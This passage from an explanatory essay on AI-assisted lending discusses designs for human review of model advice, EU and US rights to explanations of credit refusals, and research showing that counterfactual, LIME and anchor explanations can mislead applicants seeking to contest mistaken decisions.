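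In the ten datasets, about a fifth to a half of cases needed a second person. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled staff for this role. The gain over AI advice was larger when the second person was among the best performers, and became a small loss when that person was among the weakest. Because the results come from recombining past answers, they do not show whether people would take less care if they knew a colleague might settle the case.

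### An order of choices for a designer

A designer should first ask what the decision-maker can find out that the AI cannot. If the answer is nothing and the AI is more accurate, a person reviewing each case is unlikely to catch its errors, and the organisation should put its effort into testing the model.

Otherwise, it makes sense to try the options below in order. The first two add little work to each decision. Separate judgements come next because they have the broadest evidence, although they require extra staff. Answering first is known to lead people to ignore some good advice, and the evidence on evaluative AI is conflicting.

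| Design | Conditions that favour it | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Link the main facts to their sources and ask about specific gaps | People can check a fact in seconds | People miss planted errors as often as they do with the prediction alone |
| Show the AI's confidence | On past cases, confidence was clearly lower for wrong predictions | Many wrong predictions have high confidence, or people override sure and unsure predictions equally often |
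| Collect separate judgements | People are accurate without AI, and skilled staff can settle disagreements | The AI alone is more accurate, or the second person sides with it as often when it is wrong as when it is right |
| Ask for an answer first | Only one person is available, and wrong advice is especially harmful | People keep their first answer even when the AI is right, or enter anything to get past the screen |
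| Give evidence for and against | Decisions are few and difficult, with several plausible options | People do not open the evidence, or decide no better than with a recommendation |

The designs can be combined. A lender could collect separate judgements and give the second officer links to the bank statements, so that disagreements lead to a check of the facts as well as another opinion.

How often officers override the AI is a poor measure of whether these designs help them catch errors. An override rate of 2% could mean that the model is nearly always right or that nobody is checking it. Regular tests with planted errors would show whether officers are checking.

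## Giving the affected person grounds to challenge a decision

The fourth claim behind the explainability requirement is that an explanation lets affected people challenge a decision. For this to work, a refused applicant must be entitled to an explanation, and it must give her grounds to challenge the refusal.

### What the law entitles her to

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from basing a decision with legal or similarly significant effects solely on automated processing, unless a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person affected has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

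*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, addressed the risk that lenders could escape these duties by buying scores from another company. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined how it calculates scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers make the decisions. The Court ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had it ruled otherwise, the agency would have owed her no explanation, and the lender generally could not have given one because it does not have the information.

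In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied". A plausible account is therefore not enough if it does not match the real calculation, and a company cannot use the complexity of its model as a reason not to explain it.

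An expert appointed by the Austrian court had wanted CK to receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a year of other scores to check them against. The EU Court ruled that neither a complex formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough.

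The same judgment bases CK's right to see and verify the data about her on the opening words of Article 15(1), not on the right to an explanation. An applicant who asks only why a lender refused her may therefore get a lawful answer that doesn't include the data held about her.

Companies can no longer withhold information from the affected person just by invoking trade secrets. A company that thinks the information is protected must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

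Two newer laws cover decisions in which a human takes part. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive (reproduced by Lawplayer) covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026) says the directive's rules apply from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act (reproduced in RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*) covers decisions based on most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for credit. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* notes that Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation.

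US law gives people who are refused credit a right to reasons and a way to check any credit report the lender used. The lender must give its specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she missed the required score. If it relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. She can then get a free copy and dispute any mistakes.

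| Law | Decisions covered | What the applicant can obtain | Review of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Solely automated, with significant effects | Her data and the procedure actually applied | She can contest it and ask for human intervention |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | She can request one |
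| AI Act, Article 86 | Based on most Annex III systems, with significant effects | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Not included |
| US credit law | Refusals of credit | The main reasons and her credit report | No general right, but she can dispute the report |

Article 86 is the weakest of the European rights for someone who wants a refusal reversed, because it grants an explanation but not a review. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must still enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

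Existing methods may struggle to meet that standard. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked nine experts in data protection law to judge explanations of a fictional bank's refusals. The bank's model was a random forest that was right about 81.5% of the time. The experts saw SHAP charts and, depending on the group, counterfactuals or if-then rules. They found the explanations hard to understand and short of information, and no method clearly complied with the GDPR. They judged compliance by how well an explanation would help people use their rights.

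Each expert judged explanations for two customers, one whom the model had correctly rated as high risk and one whom it had wrongly rated as high risk. Their answers differed little between the two. Nine people are too few to prove much, but the result is what one would expect if the explanations contained no sign of which refusal was the mistake.

### Recourse and contestation

A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that the refusal was right, while one who contests it believes that she would have repaid the loan all along. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) describe recourse as changing both the facts and the decision, and contestation as changing only the decision, to match the existing facts.

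Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that the lender and an applicant seeking recourse can both gain if the applicant becomes a better risk, whereas an applicant contesting a decision is looking for a mistake that the lender may prefer to keep hidden.

Seeking recourse and challenging a decision also require different information. Advice on recourse should name things the applicant can change, such as her debt, while a complaint about discrimination usually concerns things she cannot change, such as her race or age. A single counterfactual will therefore rarely serve both purposes, and a lender that sends only advice on what to change has assumed that its decision was correct.

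### An error somewhere nearby

Legal scholars have suggested that people could challenge decisions by comparing explanations with common sense. If an explanation shows that an applicant would have had a better chance by asking for a larger loan, the model seems faulty and the refusal doubtful. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this reasoning establishes less than it seems to, even when the common sense is correct.

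They illustrate the problem with a decision tree trained on German credit data. It refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344, but would have accepted the same person asking for 1,382. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The model refuses the smaller request and accepts the larger one.
2. Two applications this similar deserve the same decision.
3. The model is therefore wrong about at least one of them.
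4. It may be wrong to accept the larger request, in which case it was right to refuse the smaller one.

The error the applicant has found may not be in her own case. In an example from Freiesleben and colleagues, a lender should accept people whose chance of repaying is at least 50%, but its model accepts everyone whose chance is between 25% and 75% and refuses everyone else. Someone with a 20% chance is correctly refused. Their counterfactual is a similar person with a chance just above 25%, whom the model accepts by mistake.

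LIME, which approximates the model near one case with a simple formula, supports an even weaker conclusion. For the German applicant, it gave the size of the loan a positive weight, meaning that asking for more raised the predicted chance of repayment. If common sense is right that a larger loan is never safer, and LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, then some of the model's probabilities nearby must be wrong. The decisions may still all be right. Suppose the true risk of default is 40% on a loan of €10,000 and 42% on one of €11,000, while the model estimates 45% and 43%. The model wrongly rates the larger loan as safer, but a lender that refuses any loan with a risk above 20% should still refuse both.

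The third method is anchors, which are rules that are enough to determine the model's decision. According to one anchor in the German data, the model refuses applicants who have a poor current account and want a loan for more than 31 months. A sensible lender might think that anyone with good savings should get such a loan. Some past applicants had good savings but also met the anchor's conditions, so if the savings rule is sound, the model is wrong about them. This does not help a refused applicant without good savings. The anchor also adds little to the case of an applicant with good savings, because she can already argue from the savings rule that her refusal was wrong.

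The German example is extreme because the researchers deliberately used an overgrown decision tree that was only 68% accurate and picked the refused applicant with the closest counterfactual. Their proofs do not depend on this example, but the proofs cover only counterfactuals, LIME and anchors. Freiesleben and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that other explanation methods have the same limit.

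Common sense can also be wrong about whether a small difference should change a decision. A 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be alike in every other way, yet only the 18-year-old can legally sign the contract. A lender has to set a cutoff somewhere between acceptance and refusal, and two nearly identical applicants can get different decisions without any error. A very close counterfactual may therefore show only that the applicant was near the cutoff.

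### Evidence about the decision itself

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision by the lender's own standards: wrong data, conflicting predictions from equally good models, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

**Wrong data.** Suppose the lender's file puts the applicant's debt at €15,000 because it still lists a €4,000 loan that she has repaid. She actually owes €11,000. She earns €30,000, so the model treats any debt above €12,000 as high. Based on high debt and a late payment, the model puts her risk at 45%, and the lender refuses her.

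A counterfactual explanation shows that she would have got the loan with a debt of €12,000 instead of €15,000. This is faithful to the model and identifies the right feature, but it doesn't show that the €15,000 figure is wrong. Someone who doesn't know her exact total might start saving €3,000 to pay off a debt she no longer has. Only checking the file against her loan statements shows that the true figure was €11,000. When the lender runs the model again with that figure, her predicted risk is 15%, below the 20% limit.

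The new result is strong evidence because the lender cannot easily reject it. If the lender trusts the model enough to refuse people, it should also trust its result for the correct data. To make this case, the applicant needs to see the data the lender used and have the model run again with corrected values. The error may be one she could not have guessed, such as a duplicate entry or the court record of someone with the same name.

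**Conflicting predictions.** Developers can often train many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. Suppose a lender trains 100 models, of which 70 refuse an applicant and 30 accept her. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong about her, so a lender that picks one model at random has at least a 30% chance of picking a wrong one. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend telling applicants about such disagreements.

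That 30% describes how the lender chooses a model, not the probability that this refusal is wrong. Even if all 100 models agreed, the refusal could still be wrong, because they could all be using the same false debt. A 70–30 split is a good reason for a person to review the file, but a false entry is a stronger reason to reverse the decision.

A person can challenge a decision by pointing to relevant facts that the model ignored. A student accused of cheating can show the professor early drafts or the document's version history, but a model with a fixed list of features cannot use evidence outside that list. Similarly, a loan applicant might have signed a contract for a better-paid job, which the lender's records do not yet show.

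Freiesleben and colleagues argue that lenders should consider such facts, and offer a proof that extra information cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions if the model uses it perfectly. This holds when both kinds of mistake count equally, but not at every risk limit. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 15% risk of default. A lender with a 20% limit accepts them all, and on average 15 default. A new fact then separates them into 50 people with a 5% risk and 50 with a 25% risk, so the lender refuses the second group. On average, 2.5 of the people it accepts default and 37.5 of those it refuses would have repaid, so it makes 40 wrong decisions instead of 15.

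The lender still gains, because a 20% limit implies that refusing a good borrower costs it only a quarter as much as a default. Its total cost falls from the equivalent of 15 defaults to about 12. More information therefore helps the lender, but not necessarily applicants as a group. An individual applicant is better off because she can choose which facts to submit, so the lender should ask what she has left out.

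Someone then has to judge how much the new fact matters, because the model cannot. The outcome is therefore negotiated more than recalculated, and the applicant has to explain why her new job lowers her risk enough to change the decision.

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to all three kinds of evidence. The argument is strongest for evidence of wrong data, because the Court has confirmed that people can check the data about them. The right to give one's point of view supports a right to submit new facts. A right to know how other models would have decided is more speculative, and the 2025 judgment does not mention one.

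### Whether pointing to the data is enough

Wachter and colleagues saw contesting decisions as one use of counterfactual explanations. They argue, in a passage that Huang and Grote quote, that knowing the key variables behind a decision can help people exercise their right to contest it. In the loan example, the applicant at least learns from the counterfactual to check her debt first. That could save her a lot of time if the lender holds hundreds of entries about her.

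How useful this help is depends on what a challenge has to achieve. Freiesleben and colleagues ask what would justify overturning a decision. Huang and Grote ask only for information that shows a serious possibility of error and so should trigger a review. An applicant who sees "€15,000" in a counterfactual and knows that she has just repaid a loan could meet this lower standard before she has proved an error.

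But the counterfactual may concern the wrong variable. Suppose the lender recorded her debt correctly as €15,000, but recorded her income as €30,000 when it is €40,000. Her debt is then 37.5% of her income, below the 40% limit, so the lender should have accepted her. The lender might still tell her that she would have got the loan with a debt of €12,000. She would check her debt, find it correct and conclude that the refusal was fair.

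Huang and Grote describe a similar mortgage application and conclude that the bank should ask the applicant to confirm that its records are correct and up to date. They say this guarantees that any error will be found, but people overlook errors, and some errors are not in the records. In their own example, one possible cause of error is a faulty formula for dividing debt by income. Every entry would then look correct, but an applicant who knows her ratio is 37.5% would notice the problem if the bank gave her the counterfactual that her ratio had to be below 40%. Giving people both the recorded facts and a counterfactual would catch more errors than either alone.

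Counterfactuals are most useful when the complaint is about discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that the model would have offered him an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he does not need to show that the prediction was inaccurate, because the decision depended on his race, which the employer is not allowed to consider. Freiesleben and colleagues' result does not affect this use, because they do not consider ethical grounds for a challenge.

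He may still never receive that counterfactual, because many changes could have reversed the decision and the employer can choose to tell him about a different one, such as one more year of experience. Testing each forbidden feature separately can also miss discrimination, because a model might reject a Black woman and accept her only if both her race and her gender were changed. With three such features there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

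Even the right counterfactual may not be enough to challenge a decision. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for service jobs whose employers screened applicants with a personality test. Learning that a better test result would have got him an interview would have helped him, but he would also have had to show that his illness affected the result and was irrelevant to the work. Reports from his earlier jobs could support the claim that it was irrelevant. Another applicant with the same counterfactual might have no such reports.

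Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put their own questions to the model. The loan applicant could ask what happens if her debt is €11,000, if her income is €40,000 or if the late payment disappears. This takes the choice of counterfactual away from the lender. The number of questions has to be limited, because with enough answers someone could reconstruct the model or infer private information about others. People may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest giving them a case worker, who would know from earlier cases which questions tend to reveal errors, though this would cost far more than an automatic letter.

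A lender can provide much of this help more cheaply. Its refusal letter could list the recorded facts the model used, say where each came from, give a counterfactual, and offer to rerun the model with any figures the applicant corrects. The letter should also name someone who can reverse the decision, because evidence won't help the applicant if nobody can act on it.

### When fewer appeals is a good result

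Explanations can also make people less likely to challenge a decision. In a study of court decisions with 859 UK adults, explanations raised trust and lowered people's intention to appeal. A lender might see the same effect and report it as a success, because it would receive fewer complaints and people would seem more satisfied.

A drop in appeals is a good result if the people who stop appealing had no grounds, since an applicant who learns that her debt was too high can start paying it off instead of waiting for weeks. But the drop is a bad result if the explanation reassures people who were refused by mistake. CK's case shows that a clear explanation can fail to reflect the decision. The information she received was favourable to her, but it did not describe the assessment that led to her being refused the contract.

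The total number of appeals cannot distinguish these outcomes. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and tries two kinds of letter:

| What refused applicants receive | Appeals by the 900 correctly refused | Appeals by the 100 wrongly refused | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| A reassuring explanation | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| An explanation with the recorded facts | 60 | 60 | 120 |

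Both letters cut appeals by 40%. People leave 76 mistakes unchallenged when they receive the reassuring letter, compared with 60 when they receive nothing and 40 when they receive the letter with the recorded facts.

Researchers can test whether explanations help people challenge mistaken decisions by giving volunteers invented refusals, some of which rest on an error that the volunteers could find in the accompanying documents. They should count appeals against correct and mistaken refusals separately, and include a group that receives no explanation. Volunteers' stated intention to appeal may not predict what people do when an appeal takes real time and effort.

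To measure how often its explanations lead people to accept mistaken refusals, a lender can check the records of a random sample of refused applicants, including those who never complained. If it checked only people who appealed, it would miss everyone who had wrongly accepted a refusal because of the explanation.
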